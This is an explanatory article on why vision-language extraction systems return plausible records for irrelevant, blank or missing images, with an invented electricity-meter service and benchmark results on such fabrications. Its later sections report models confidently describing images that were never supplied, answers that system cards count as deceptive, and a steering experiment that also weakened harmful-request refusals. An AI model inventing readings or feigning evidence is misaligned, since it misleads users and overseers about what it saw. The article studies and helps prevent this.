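# Irrelevant images in vision-language extraction systems: why models answer anyway, and how to detect and decline them

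## How a vision-language model turns a picture into form fields

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many companies use VLMs in extraction systems, which turn a document or photo into a fixed set of fields so that a database can store the result without anyone typing it in. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of work among the most common uses of language models, and gives invoices and medical records as examples.

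Extraction systems eventually receive irrelevant images, which do not show the kind of thing the task is about. The useful response is to decline, which means reporting that the input does not support an answer. Instead, the system often returns a complete, plausible record, partly because of how the model works. A concrete service makes this easier to follow.

Suppose an electricity supplier asks its customers to photograph their meters. Powershop, a New Zealand electricity company, does this on its page *Send us a quick photo of your meter*, which specifies that the reading and serial number must be in focus and free of glare. Our hypothetical supplier wants a record with three fields: "serial_number", a string of eight digits; "reading", a non-negative number; and "unit", either kWh or MWh. A formal list of fields with their types and permitted values is called a schema.

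### One valid photo

A customer sends a sharp photo of a meter with the serial number 40718265 and a display showing 18213 kWh.

The photo first reaches an image encoder, a neural network that divides the picture into small squares (patches) and computes a list of numbers, an embedding, for each one. The embedding summarises what the patch shows, such as an edge of plastic casing or part of a printed 7. A second, much smaller network, the projector, converts those embeddings into the kind that the third part, a language model, uses for text. Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and each token has its own embedding. The language model therefore receives the picture as a sequence of extra tokens that don't correspond to particular pieces of text.

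*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a widely used open model with this three-part design, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes another. Qwen3-VL's projector merges each two-by-two block of patch embeddings into a single visual token. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so an image of H by W pixels yields H × W / (16 × 16 × 4) visual tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025). A photo of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A meter digit 60 pixels wide would span about two tokens.

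Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the text question and a is the answer. Z is the projected patches, emb(q) is the embeddings of the question's tokens, and the semicolon joins the two end to end. The language model, f, processes the patches exactly as it processes words. The projector can be surprisingly small. Lee and colleagues added vision to a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters by training only a projector with 50 million.

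The language model then produces the record, one token after another:

```json
{"serial_number": "40718265", "reading": 18213, "unit": "kWh"}
```

The format is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named fields. Ordinary software parses the text, checks it against the schema and writes the three values to the billing database without anyone looking at the photo.

Even here the values can be wrong. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the BAAI FlagEval Team (2025) tested 18 models of that year on photos of measuring instruments, including electricity meters. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right unit for 96.2% of the real photos but the right value for only 30.7%. Most of the errors were on dials and rulers, and the same model's accuracy on digital displays was 80.2%. These scores are old for a fast-moving field, but the gap still matters because a model can often infer a unit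 from an instrument's general appearance, while it has to read a value from particular pixels.

### Where the tokens come from

At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that precedes it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A selection rule picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or simply by taking the largest. The chosen token joins the context, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

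p(a | x, q) = p(a₁ | x, q) × p(a₂ | x, q, a₁) × p(a₃ | x, q, a₁, a₂) × …

For the meter, suppose the record so far ends in "182" and the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. With a sharp photo, the token "1" might get a probability of 0.97, with the rest shared among the other candidates. With a smudged display, "1" might get 0.55 and "7" 0.40. (These probabilities are made up.) A token's probability measures how well it fits as the next token, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. On a clear photo of a meter, that tracks what the meter shows. But it isn't the probability that the reading is right, and the two diverge when there is no meter. The token probabilities at each step add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so some token always ranks highest.

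Training sets these probabilities. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, including visual question-answering data. A question-answering example consists of an image, a question and an answer. One item in the FlagEval Team's benchmark, which is meant for testing but has the same format, pairs a photo of an electricity meter with the question "What is the reading on this measuring instrument?" and the answer 22937 kWh.

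During training on such triples, the model computes the probability of the listed answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Lee and colleagues trained their projector this way on 131,072 conversations about images. Because the penalty depends only on the probability of the listed answer, it doesn't distinguish between a model that reads the picture and one that infers the answer from the wording of the question. A model can answer many questions correctly without the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, the system that Lee and colleagues built scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would score 12.2%.

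The supplier also provides a prompt and the schema. The prompt is the text the model receives with the photo, for instance "Read the serial number, the reading and the unit from this electricity meter." It defines the task, but it also presupposes that the photo shows a meter, and the supplier's software attaches the same prompt to every upload.

The schema fixes the form of the answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a developer guide, lists data extraction from images among the feature's uses and promises valid JSON with the right field types and no missing required fields. The feature uses constrained decoding, which restricts the model to tokens that keep the output valid under the schema. OpenAI's similar feature requires developers to mark every field as required, but they can allow a field to be null. The invented supplier does not allow null values. Google's *Improving Structured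 Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) recommends guaranteed formats for extracting data and filling databases, which is what the supplier is doing.

### A receipt and a dog

A month later the same customer uploads a supermarket receipt by mistake. The encoder, the projector and the language model process it just as they processed the meter photo. Receipts are full of clearly printed digits, and these models are trained heavily on reading print. The Qwen Team, for example, collected 30 million real-world images for text recognition and synthesised about as many again. The receipt's eight-digit transaction number could pass for the serial number requested in the prompt, and the balance of 18452 loyalty points near the bottom could pass for the reading.

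Illustration, an invented record for the receipt:

```json
{"serial_number": "50318842", "reading": 18452, "unit": "kWh"}
```

The model has read both numbers correctly from the picture but put them in fields where they do not belong. Only "kWh" does not appear on the paper. The false reading also happens to be believable, because it is 239 kWh above last month's.

Another customer uploads a photo of a dog on a lawn. The photo contains no digits, so every digit in the record must come from somewhere else.

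Illustration, an invented record for the dog:

```json
{"serial_number": "20483716", "reading": 12847, "unit": "kWh"}
```

There is some evidence, though thin, that the model does register the dog. Lee and colleagues gave their system a picture of a dog on grass and estimated which word best matched each patch at each layer of the language model. From layer 12 of 78, the estimate for the patches covering the dog was "dog". This is only one picture and one system, but it suggests that the content of an irrelevant image can be present inside the model early on and have no effect on whether the model produces a record.

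When the picture shows a dog instead of a meter, the model has only its expectations to draw on, so it fills the fields with the most probable digits after a prompt about a meter and an opening such as "reading". Each digit becomes part of the context for the next, so the number ends up with the usual length and look. A milder version occurs with relevant pictures. The FlagEval Team found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of real clock photos, and they suggest that the language model's expectations sometimes bias the values it predicts.

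Both records are fabrications, meaning concrete values for something the input does not contain. OpenAI warns developers that the model will always try to follow the schema, and that this can produce hallucinations (a looser word for invented content) when the input is unrelated to the schema.

The software that receives the two records parses each one as valid JSON. It then checks for three fields, with eight digits in the first, a number above zero in the second and a permitted unit in the third. The receipt record and the dog record both pass, as the good one did, because the checks test only form and all three records have the same form. Nothing in the records shows that the second photo was of a receipt and the third of a dog.

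Singh and colleagues found that a valid form can still contain many wrong values, even when the input contains the answers. GPT-5.4, which ranked first on their overall leaderboard, passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct (both figures are weighted averages). For records that came from images, the best model's value accuracy was 67.2%. The models received those images as transcribed text, so poor image recognition by the models cannot explain the errors. In one example, which any schema validator would accept, a list of occupations includes "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist".

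The supplier could compare the serial number with the one on the customer's account, and both false records would probably fail that check. But the check needs information from outside the record. A service that reads receipts for expense claims may have nothing to compare with, because every document is new.

### Declining is different from a safety refusal

For the receipt and the dog, the supplier wants the system to decline. This is often called "refusing" too, which causes confusion because models also refuse requests that could do harm. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and counts refusal over potential harm as a form of it. For an extraction system, declining and safety refusal need separate names. A model declines when it lacks the evidence for an answer, whereas a safety refusal turns down a harmful or disallowed request, often one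 the model could fulfil.

When an OpenAI model refuses for safety reasons, the response contains a field named "refusal". Anthropic returns a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason and details of the policy category. A photo of a dog may be useless input, but it breaks no policy, so neither signal should appear, and a dashboard that counts refusals will show nothing unusual.

Inside the model, abstaining from an unanswerable question and refusing a harmful request are separate but linked behaviours. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) averaged the internal activations of each of three open language models over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. They extracted what this difference had in common across three datasets, which gave them a direction in the model's activation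 space. They computed a second direction in a similar way from harmful and harmless requests. Then they shifted the models' activations along each direction while asking who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, a question with a well-known answer. Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person when shifted along the first direction, and that it could not provide information on that when shifted along the second.

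The two directions produce different kinds of reply. Pushing the models backwards along the first direction, away from declining, also made them stop refusing 72% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the model. An engineer who edits a model's activations so that it declines fewer good meter photos might therefore also weaken its safety behaviour. The experiments used only text questions, so it is unknown whether the same happens with images.

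### Where the error can be stopped

The system can stop the receipt and the dog at three points. Software can examine the upload and reject it before the language model generates any tokens. The model itself can decline to fill in the fields. After the model has produced a record, another check can reject it before it reaches the billing database. The checks before and after the model are often gates, which compare a score with a threshold and accept or reject accordingly. At any of the three points, the system can also wrongly reject a good photo of a meter, and the customer then has to go back to the meter and take another.

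## What counts as an out-of-distribution image

The supplier needs a definition of what to reject, wherever it puts its check. The definition has to cover images like the receipt and the dog without excluding good meter photos. Researchers usually call irrelevant images like these two "out-of-distribution" (OOD). They developed the idea for classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of categories, and it fits VLMs less well.

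### The classical definition

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. The distribution, written P(X, Y), is the probability of each possible image X together with its correct label Y. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier can choose only food categories, so it labels each selfie as a dish unless something rejects the image.

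Suppose the electricity supplier trains a small classifier on daytime photos from its archive, with the labels "mechanical counter" and "digital display". A customer then photographs a digital display by torchlight. The picture looks unlike anything in the archive, but "digital display" is still the correct label. This is a covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the correct label for a given picture, does not. The receipt is a semantic shift because it belongs to a category the classifier has no label for. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P′ is the distribution in use. The formula alone would also cover a year in which many customers switch to digital displays, but Yang and colleagues also require that OOD pictures share no labels with the training data.

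Most OOD research treats only semantic shift as grounds for rejection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog and therefore counts as in-distribution. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), however, the leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on appearance that they could easily mistake a familiar category in unfamiliar conditions for a new one. A detector that made this mistake would reject the torchlit meter.

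Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the earlier literature, including its founding papers, had no formal definition of OOD data, so they wrote one. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution (ID, for "in-distribution") if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D of inputs and labels such that

∬_D p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and ∬_D p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

Some region contains nearly all of the new distribution and almost none of the reference distribution. Photos of cars meet this condition for an animal classifier.

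The definition compares whole distributions, but the supplier has to decide about one upload at a time. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that only the training pictures are indisputably in-distribution. When they brightened a set of test photos in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step clearly marked the point where the photos became OOD. It can also be unclear what counts as a new category. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs. By that reasoning, a new model of electricity meter would be OOD for the supplier.

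Researchers also grade OOD pictures as near or far, and near ones are harder to detect. The textbook measures distance in feature space, that is, between the numbers the model computes from each picture. In the first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors, far pictures differed from the training set in general appearance as well as in category. For a training set with 1,000 diverse categories, Zhang and colleagues based the split on how well existing detectors did. A gas meter is a near case for the supplier and a dog is a far one. But distance in appearance is a poor guide to how believable the false record will be. The receipt looks nothing like a meter, yet its printed digits fit the fields about as well as a gas meter's would.

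### Models that have seen almost everything

The classical definition works best when the training data are narrow and someone knows what is in them. A VLM's training data usually meet neither condition. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public sources into an open training collection of 24 million samples, including 33,616 from SROIE, a dataset of scanned receipts. Photos of dogs are common on the web. Relative to such data, the receipt and the dog are both in-distribution, so a rule that rejected only OOD images would accept them, and it might well reject a rare old electricity meter.

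Outsiders often can't check whether a model saw a given kind of image during training, because the developers of many leading models don't publish their training data. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, compare a small classifier trained on ten categories with a VLM that sorts pictures into the same ten. The small classifier never saw pictures of other categories during training. The paper lists whether the VLM did as "Unknown but very likely". Language models raise the same difficulty. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on synthetic stories without typing errors, then added typing errors to get inputs that were certainly OOD.

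### OODBench

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OODBench* that defining out-of-distribution images by category fails for VLMs. A classifier has a closed list of categories, so a new category is easy to identify. A VLM accepts any description in words, and its categories have no clear boundaries or complete list. They argue that collecting very rare objects doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify that a model has never seen them, and such objects may have little to do with real use.

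Lin and colleagues instead base their definition on how VLMs learn. Training ties pictures to text mainly through the principal objects in a scene, so a model gets little practice with the rest. They therefore call an object OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form. The definition applies to a picture paired with a category it contains. For example, a street scene could be ordinary when paired with "car" but OOD when paired with "bicycle" if the bicycle is half hidden.

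The test uses pictures from two collections of everyday scenes (COCO and LVIS) and two of city driving (nuScenes and Cityscapes). Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched each category name. A model flagged a pair if the score was below 0.05 or if another category outscored the correct one. Pairs that both models flagged went into a hard set, pairs that only one flagged went into a simple set, and people inspected samples of the result. The final test has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each pair yields two, such as "Does this image contain a bicycle?" and "Does this image not contain a bicycle?", so that a model can't gain by always saying yes.

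All ten VLMs in the test did worse on the hard pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.95% on ordinary pairs to 73.37% on simple OOD pairs and 65.13% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 91.66% to 58.49%. The models often overlooked objects. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-8B found 84% of the objects in ordinary pairs and 41% in hard ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard pairs from 63.54% to 73.45%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs to 78.13%. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

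It is less clear whether the test measures distance from the training data. Lin and colleagues selected pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 match badly, and LLaVA-NeXT uses a CLIP image encoder, so some of the drop in accuracy results from the selection method. Replacing one or both scoring models changed the accuracy of four VLMs by at most 2.2 points, but the replacements also learned by matching pictures to text and could share the same weaknesses. Stronger evidence comes from their estimate that such pairs make up at most 5% of the training data for 49 of 50 open models.

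Lin and colleagues also use the terms inconsistently, calling their definition semantic but elsewhere saying that the benchmark applies covariate shifts. By the classical definitions, the shifts are mostly covariate, since the bicycle is in the picture and "yes" is the correct answer. OODBench therefore tests whether a model notices something that is present. Its results are little help in predicting whether a model will decline when the requested thing is absent, which is the supplier's problem with the receipt.

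### Reasons to keep the classical notion

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), even very large models are limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong about rare cases. In a small example, Wang and Nalisnick asked the open model Qwen2.5 7B to describe the same picture several times. Its captions varied for a badly corrupted photo, as one would hope. They hardly varied for a galaxy whose spiral arms human annotators disagreed about, probably because the model's training included too little astronomy for it to detect the ambiguity. An obscure industrial meter could be a similar case.

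Knowing what a model was trained on also helps in judging its test results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the task's goal or hidden assumptions change. If the supplier tests a VLM on public meter photos that were in its training set, the score will overstate how well the model reads new ones.

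Yang and colleagues argue that in high-risk work, such as classifying medical images, a model should make predictions only for images like its training data and reject any that deviate, even if the correct label is unchanged. The supplier doesn't need to be that strict, but it would want to know if a new type of meter started to appear in its uploads, because the model's accuracy could fall on those photos even if they were all sharp and valid. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that suits this situation, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on the set drops below a chosen threshold.

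The classical definition applies easily to a small classifier that the supplier trains itself, because the supplier knows exactly which photos went into it. So "OOD" is worth keeping as the name for a relation between an input and a particular model's training data, but the receipt needs a different name.

### A definition tied to the task

For CLIP and similar models, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user named, whatever the model saw in training. Wang and Nalisnick likewise speak of inputs outside the prompt's scope, and mention accidental uploads as a source.

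For extraction, the definition has to refer to the requested output, which is the set of values that the schema describes. An input, meaning the picture together with the prompt, is unusable when it does not support that output. The picture's class is not enough to decide this, because a photo of an electricity meter can be impossible to read when there is a glaring reflection in front of the meter.

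A picture supports a value if the value can be worked out from what the picture shows. One way to test this is to ask whether the picture would have looked different if the true value had been different. If a customer's meter had read 20000 kWh instead of 18213, a sharp photo of it would have shown different digits. A photo of a dog, or of a receipt showing 18452 loyalty points, would have looked the same. A meter reading guessed from either of those photos is unsupported even if it is correct.

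Guérin and colleagues prefer a definition that depends on the model. They argue that a monitor should reject whatever the model gets wrong, and they call such inputs "out of model scope":

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer, Ω(x) is the correct one, and D_f is the model's scope. The supplier also cares about this, since a misread dial produces a wrong bill. But the scope changes with every new model, and the remedy is different. When the model misreads a legible dial, the supplier needs a better model, and another photo from the customer wouldn't help.

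### Kinds of unusable input

Several faults can leave a value unsupported, and the customer needs different advice for each. A photo of the wrong meter may be usable, but the table includes it because it is easy to confuse with the other inputs.

| Kind of input | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant image | A receipt or a dog | Decline the whole record and ask for a photo of the meter |
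| Unreadable image | The right meter, with glare across the display | Decline what cannot be read and ask for a better photo |
| Missing or blank image | A failed upload, or a black frame | Decline the whole record and ask the customer to upload again |
| Wrong instance of the right kind | The neighbour's meter | Read it correctly, then compare the serial number with the account |
| Question with a false premise | A request for the night-rate reading of a meter with only one rate | Decline and correct the premise |
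| Valid image that lacks one field | A close-up of the display, with the serial number outside the frame | Return the reading and the unit, and decline the serial number |

Miyai and colleagues describe a task called Unsolvable Problem Detection. One of its tests uses pictures and questions that don't match, which is roughly the case of an irrelevant image.

Electricity companies often have to deal with unreadable images. In *Towards Image-based Automatic Meter Reading in Unconstrained Scenarios*, Laroca, Araujo and colleagues (2020) published 12,500 photos taken in the field by employees of Copel, a Brazilian electricity company, including 2,500 in which nobody can read the meter. The round number suggests that the researchers chose the proportion, so it may not be the rate in daily work. They call a meter faulty if it displays no reading, such as when its screen is blank, and illegible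 if dirt, reflections or water vapour hide the digits. A second photo may avoid a reflection, but a blank screen needs a technician.

The picture of the neighbour's meter is usable under the supplier's ordinary prompt, which asks for the values on "this electricity meter", because all three values can be read from it. It would be unusable if the prompt asked for the reading of meter 40718265.

A missing field and a false premise can look alike because the requested value is absent from the picture in both cases. The serial number is a missing field because it exists and a wider photo would include it. Asking for the night-rate reading of a meter that doesn't record one is a false premise because no photo can show it. The standard prompt also has a false premise whenever the customer uploads a photo of a dog, but then the problem is the upload rather than the prompt.

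### Hard cases

A system should decline the whole record when the picture doesn't show the thing the fields describe. If the thing is there but some values are missing, the system should decide field by field whether to answer, which requires a schema that allows empty fields. Five pictures show where this rule is harder to apply.

A utility bill that prints the meter reading is out of distribution when the supplier wants the meter's current reading. The bill may show the serial number, a reading and "kWh" in clean type, but that reading is from an earlier date, and the bill doesn't show how much the meter has advanced since. The system should decline the whole record. The same image would be a good input for a service that digitises old bills, so the supplier's prompt should specify the reading currently on the display.

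**A photo of a screen showing a meter** may have stripes and reflections from the screen, but if the digits are legible, the system can treat it like any other meter photo and decide field by field. The picture may be old, but so may an ordinary photo from the customer's phone, and extraction can't establish the age of either. Age matters more when the photo serves as evidence. Laroca and colleagues describe regions where employees photograph each meter as proof of the reading, and a company that relies on these photos could reasonably ban photos of screens by a separate rule.

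A **gas meter** is likely to cause the most trouble, because it also has a serial number and a reading, and perhaps only the unit, cubic metres, distinguishes it from an electricity meter. The system should decline the whole record. If it decided field by field, it might drop the unit and keep the rest, which would put a gas reading on an electricity account.

When a meter photo is blurred, the system should decide field by field. The serial number is often printed on a plate, so it may be legible even when the display is not. The system should record a reading only if the blur leaves one possible value. Guérin and colleagues ask a different question about one heavily brightened photo, which is whether it still shows a dog, but the supplier needs the digits rather than the category. If the first digit could be a 1 or a 7, the reading is either 18213 or 78213, and the system should decline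 that field. If no field is legible, it should decline the whole record. When a mechanical digit is caught halfway between 4 and 5, a convention can settle the reading. Copel records the lower digit, or 9 when the wheel is turning from 9 to 0.

**A dog beside a meter.** The system should accept this photo and read the meter, because the dog doesn't make the meter harder to read. A gate that looks only at the main subject might reject the photo. A VLM asked whether the photo contains an electricity meter might also reject it if the meter is small and the dog fills the frame. OODBench is directly relevant here because the ten models it tested tended to miss marginal objects.

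## How often models answer when the image does not support the task

Models often answer a question even when researchers have removed its image or replaced it with a wrong one. Published rates range from 9% to nearly 100%. The rate varies by model, but it also depends heavily on how the prompt is worded and how answers are counted. Most of the tests ask a single question in words and don't request a record, so they are indirect evidence about extraction. Nearly all the models tested have since been superseded.

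### Missing images

If an upload fails or a bug drops the image, the model receives only the prompt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer a "mirage" when it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an input it did receive. Later work also uses "mirage" for answers that treat a blank or unrelated image as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) separates similar categories, giving "input hallucinations" their own heading beside factual hallucinations and false premises.

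Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 with 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question without an image or further instructions. If a question could also make sense on its own, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages.

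The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. On average across the categories, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. In some families, the latest version did so more often than an older one.

Some of the questions resemble extraction tasks. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it answered ninety-eight people. Both answers look like real readings of an image. The invented answers also differ between models. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

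The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction, common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction seems to work more as an assurance that a picture is there than as a prompt to check for one. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one also raised the rates sharply. Consumer chat apps detected missing pictures more often than developer interfaces did, but the rates were similar once the researchers added that line.

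An extraction service uses the developer interface, and the supplier's prompt refers to "this electricity meter" every time, so the higher figures probably better indicate what would happen if one of the supplier's uploads failed.

Good scores on image benchmarks don't rule the problem out, because models can get much of their score without the images, as Lee and colleagues' system did on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA, which has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. These figures are not mirage rates, because the prompts for most of the benchmarks required the model to choose an answer. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed.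 On a held-out test, it outscored the leading VLMs and, on average, radiologists.

The supplier is less exposed to this illusion because its prompt contains no clues to the eight digits of a serial number, so a model that gets them right must have read the picture. But accuracy on good meter photos doesn't predict how the model will respond to a photo of a dog or a failed upload.

OpenAI ran a similar test by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 9% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, against 87% for the company's earlier reasoning model, o3. (The exact figure for o3 is 86.7%, from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), a Chinese-language launch announcement, which describes the responses as confident answers about pictures that weren't there.)

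That very large improvement may be mostly limited to tests like the CharXiv one, which closely resembles GPT-5's training. OpenAI trained the model on requests with important content deliberately removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable or badly specified questions, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

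Later models in the same series did much worse on missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) splits the CharXiv test by how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly attempted an answer.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
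| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the required format when it conflicted with abstaining. That would account for the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 also did worse than its predecessor when the requirements were lenient. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be fully comparable with these figures because OpenAI did not report it separately for strict and lenient requirements.

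The strict row matters more for the supplier because a schema is a strict output requirement. A company that switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and changed nothing else could have seen many more false acceptances (unusable inputs for which the system returns a record).

OpenAI's headline figures, however, show deceptive responses falling from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Missing images are presumably rare in that traffic, so a model can improve on average while getting much worse on an input that an extraction service will certainly receive. The deception results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) have the same limitation because they also come from prompts representative of ordinary traffic.

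Some open models almost never decline. For *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photos that show the same scene from two viewpoints. They removed the photos and counted how often four open models said explicitly that they couldn't answer without them. Three of the models, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, never did.

How often Gemma 4 31B declined to answer varied widely by task. It declined all 300 questions about whether the two views were consistent and 293 of the 300 about which of two objects was closer to a third. But it declined only 21 of the 700 questions about how many objects of some kind were in the scene.

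A strict format can't be the whole reason, since all three tasks allowed only a bare answer. The counting prompt called for a single integer, roughly like the supplier's request for a meter reading. Perhaps small whole numbers are easy to guess. Without the photos, Gemma still gave the right count for 34% of the questions in which both views showed the same objects, compared with 61% when it had them. Suhas and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. It would be worth testing whether Gemma would decline a request for an eight-digit serial number.

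### Blank and mismatched images

The receipt and the dog are irrelevant images rather than missing ones. Researchers can create such cases by shuffling the images and questions within a benchmark, as Unsolvable Problem Detection does. But shuffling doesn't control how closely the wrong image resembles the right one, which matters to the supplier because a photo of a gas meter poses a very different problem from a photo of a dog.

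Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, control how closely the image resembles a valid one by changing only the image. They test each question with its valid image, an all-black image, a real but wrong image from the same domain, and an image from another domain. To copy this design, the supplier would send the question "What is the reading on this electricity meter?" with a customer's photo, a black frame, a photo of a gas meter and a photo of a dog. A photo of the neighbour's electricity meter wouldn't work as the wrong image, because it is a usable input.

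The main test has 1,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents, text in everyday scenes and video frames. Each question is paired with three invalid images, so a model can produce up to 3,000 mirages. Ahmed and colleagues first tested ten models as released. The table shows how often each model answered as if an invalid image supported the question, and how often it answered correctly with the valid image. Ahmed and colleagues also propose an explanation based on the training objective and a training method that lowers the mirage rates.

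| Model | Mirages on invalid images | Correct on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3% | 49.8% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 68.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.9% | 49.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.7% | 52.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 88.2% | 45.4% |

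Accuracy on valid images did not predict the mirage rate well in this group. InternVL3.5-8B was the most accurate model but had the second-highest mirage rate, while LLaVA-NeXT was by far the least accurate and had the second-lowest. If the supplier compared models only on good meter photos, it could easily pick one that often answers when it should decline. All ten are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are of limited interest now.

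The pooled rates combine very different results for each kind of invalid image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of the images from another domain. It wrongly declined to answer for 2.6% of the valid images. In one example, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, and the model chose the upper right quadrant.

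This model answered three times as often when shown a black rectangle as when shown a picture from another domain. A likely reason is that an unrelated picture gives the model something else to describe, while a black one contains nothing that conflicts with the question. If that holds more widely, the tests with missing images overstate how often a model would invent a reading for the dog, at least when it can reply freely. The gas meter would be harder to decline than the dog. Both guesses are based on one small model.

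Larger models in the same family answered invalid inputs less often. The pooled rate fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. It is unclear how far this trend continues. The much stronger models in Phantom-0 produced mirages most of the time, but the two tests use different inputs and counting methods, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Changing the prompt raised the rate by far more than increasing model size had lowered it. On a separate set of 500 questions, an instruction to answer directly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. This agrees with OpenAI's result for GPT-5.2, although the models and inputs differ. The supplier's prompt, which asks for three values and nothing else, is much closer to the prompt with the direct-answer instruction.

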